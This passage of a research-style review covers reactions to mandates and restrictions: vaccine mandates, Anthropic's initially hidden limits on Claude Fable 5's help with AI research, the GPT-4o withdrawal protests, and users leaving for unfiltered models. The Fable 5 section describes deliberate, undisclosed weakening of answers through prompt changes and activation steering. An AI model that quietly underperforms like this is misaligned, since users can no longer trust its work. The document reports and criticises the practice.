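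Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, asked 993 Germans to imagine that COVID-19 vaccination was either compulsory or voluntary. Compulsion raised their average reactance, or anger at the restriction, from 2.5 to 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Greater reactance went with a lower intention to get a flu vaccine, which would remain voluntary, among people who already opposed mandates, but with a higher intention among supporters. The study's figures imply that the average effect on flu vaccination was close to zero. Explaining why high vaccination rates mattered reduced the opponents' reactance somewhat.

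The two experiments are compatible. Albarracin and colleagues asked about the vaccine that the employer required, and someone who resents a requirement may still obey it to keep a job. Their results show a sign of this. People prone to reactance were more likely to comply when vaccination was required, but they felt less moral or legal obligation to get vaccinated (an average of 2.98 with the requirement and 3.29 without it). Sprengholz and colleagues looked for resentment in a different choice, where people were still free to say no.

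In *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (2021), Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles asked whether compulsion could destroy people's willingness to do something voluntarily. They surveyed the same 2,653 Germans in the spring and autumn of 2020, before any vaccine was available. The share who fully agreed to get vaccinated if the government enforced it fell from 44% to 28%, although infections had risen sharply. Agreement to voluntary vaccination hardly changed, so people had turned against enforcement more than against the vaccine.

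Schmelz and Bowles suggest three reasons why enforcement might reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated. People may resist because they feel their freedom is threatened, a response called reactance. They may stop thinking of vaccination as a moral decision once the government has made it for them. They may also take enforcement as a sign that the government doesn't trust them to do the right thing. Willingness may fall further because people copy each other, and a neighbour's vaccination shows confidence in the vaccine only if the neighbour chose it.

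A third survey suggested the danger was smaller. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) found that only 3.3% of people opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, while 16.5% opposed a mandate in all three. Three-quarters of those mandate opponents had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey, so an early mandate could have hardened opposition that would otherwise have passed. But Schmelz and Bowles estimated that a mandate in late July 2021, when 73% of adults had already had a dose, would have had little net effect on the attitudes of the rest. They would therefore advise starting with voluntary vaccination and considering compulsion only after most willing people have come forward.

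Schmelz and Bowles measured whether people were happy to get vaccinated, not whether they would comply. If a Parisian got the vaccine only to keep eating in restaurants, Oliu-Barton and colleagues would count that as a success, but Schmelz and Bowles would count it as lost willingness. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review, found more consistent results for vaccinations than for intentions to get vaccinated.

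If compulsion makes people resentful, it should affect their later voluntary decisions. Rains and Richards (2024) looked for this effect in American states in *US state vaccine mandates did not influence COVID-19 vaccination rates*. They reported that mandates had no significant effect on COVID-19 vaccination, and that states with mandates had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that banned vaccine requirements.

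CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say* explains that the mandates covered only certain groups, such as state employees, which makes the absence of an effect on COVID-19 vaccination less surprising. If a mandate covers 5% of adults and raises vaccination among them by 5 percentage points, the state's overall rate rises by only a quarter of a point, which would be very hard to detect.

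The finding about boosters and flu vaccines depends on Rains and Richards's decision to adjust for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate, which in effect compares states with similar rates. Fitzgerald argues in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up* (2024) that this adjustment can make mandates appear to cause backlash when they don't. Suppose two states both reach 70%, but one would have reached only 65% without its mandate. Its residents were less keen on vaccines to begin with, so fewer of them will get a flu vaccine even if the mandate annoyed nobody. When Fitzgerald removed the adjustment, states with mandates had higher uptake of boosters and of flu vaccines among both adults and children.

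The two groups of states differ in many other ways, so Fitzgerald doesn't conclude that mandates increased later vaccinations. States with bans may also be a poor baseline, since *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* reports that governors' bans on proof-of-vaccination rules increased vaccinations. The state comparisons therefore can't show whether American mandates caused lasting resentment. The European evidence that certificates raised vaccination is stronger, and so is the German evidence that compulsion makes some people angry.

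### Fable 5's hidden limits

A chatbot filter can work without its users' cooperation, so resentment is more likely to damage the company's reputation than to stop the filter working. Anthropic discovered this within hours of releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Users had read about the model's hidden limits on AI research in its 319-page *system card*, a document about its tests and safeguards. The passage Willison reproduced lists possible ways to weaken the model's help, including changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity.

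Anthropic expected the limits to affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations accounted for 0.1% of traffic, the limits would weaken about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users with 1% of traffic, the figure would be about 3%.

Critics objected for different reasons. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it helped people who argue that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself because Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research.

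In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Ready (2026) explained why secrecy could affect people far outside the targeted group. Ordinary software companies now train small AI models too. If Claude gave one of their programmers bad advice, the programmer couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had taken effect. If 5% of answers are poor anyway, weakening another 0.03% would account for only about 1 in 170 poor answers, but a programmer working on AI would have reason to suspect all of them.

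Anthropic announced the next day that it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would trigger the same fallback as those in biology and cybersecurity. The company explained, in a statement Willison (2026) also reproduced, that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic called its earlier choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

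The restriction itself stayed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) justifies it as a way to avoid speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips. Critics suspected a commercial motive, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. These motives can coexist, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

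Secrecy was probably the main cause of this protest. The hidden limits on AI research affected too few people to explain it, since the openly disclosed biology and cybersecurity filters interrupted many more. Some critics also accepted those filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called them frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views, and mainly criticized the limits on AI research. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* said Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict such research, but called its original approach a serious mistake. Anthropic addressed this complaint by making the limits visible, even though it expected more false positives as a result.

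Making the limit visible didn't satisfy everyone. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely, and Howard's objection applies equally to a limit that users can see. Both are prominent commentators, so their views don't show whether the affected organisations objected more to the limit itself or to its being hidden.

### The GPT-4o protests

ChatGPT's users had protested on a larger scale the previous summer. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked for its warmth. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers within days.

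Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One person had used it as a creative partner in a business and lost it without notice. Others complained mainly about the lack of choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Lai concludes that taking away users' choice was a key reason private grievances turned into a collective protest about rights. The evidence is suggestive at best. Lai searched the posts for words about lost choice and words about rights, and tested whether the two appeared together. But someone who writes that OpenAI forced a change on them is likely to mention their rights as well, whatever made them angry. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they are weak evidence about users who accepted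 the change.

People's experiences of the model and the company were more prominent in a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). About 30% of its roughly 57,000 classifiable posts concerned either experiences with GPT-4o or OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. About 11% concerned organising the protest.

In late September 2025, users found that ChatGPT was switching some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to another model, even when they had chosen GPT-4o and paid for it. The switching was part of the safeguards for users in distress that OpenAI had announced earlier that month. ChatGPT named the model only when users asked, so many learned of the switch by noticing a change in tone. The safeguard gave users answers they liked less, overrode their choice and did so without an obvious notice. Because all three grievances were present, we can't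 tell from the protest which mattered most.

The final withdrawal is a slightly better test. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, and users protested again despite the notice, so surprise can't be the whole explanation. Attachment to this particular model seems to have mattered a lot, along with the loss of choice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, although the share was higher among the paying customers who could choose it.

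Users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and concluded that a loss of empathy did not explain it. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, the strength of a protest doesn't reliably show whether the company made the right decision, because the users most at risk from their attachment to a model may protest hardest. The users' grief was still real, and OpenAI could have reduced it with a longer transition.

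### When users leave

Some ChatGPT users cancelled their subscriptions over its restrictions, and one person in Lai's sample wondered about getting used to Google's Gemini instead. Such remarks don't show how many people moved to less restricted models, and neither do Kireyev's data on refusals, which record that users stopped a conversation but not where they went next.

Age checks on pornography sites provide better evidence of how people respond when an unrestricted alternative is easy to reach. In a 2025 study of American state laws, David Lang and colleagues found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest one that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for software that hides a user's location rose by 24%. The pattern suggests that many people either left the compliant site or evaded the rule, although the study measured searches rather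 than visits.

If AI users behave similarly, the effect on safety depends on who leaves. Suppose a filter stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. If the people behind 40 of those requests move to an equally capable model with no filter, the first company's filter stops only 57 of the original 100. When harmless users leave, the filter still stops as many dangerous requests as before, but the company loses their money and their reports of false refusals. Someone planning an attack has the most to gain from moving, so dangerous users may leave at a higher rate than harmless ones.

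Switching models to avoid a filter matters less if the alternative is much weaker. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report used only less capable Claude models and, the company estimated, got much less help as a result. A filter on the best model therefore protects the public most while that model is much more capable than any unfiltered one.

A government could reduce the problem by requiring every company to have similar filters, but dissatisfied users could still complain, evade the filters or push to repeal the requirement. In 1974 almost every new car in the United States had a seat belt interlock, so drivers who hated it disconnected it or wrote to Congress.
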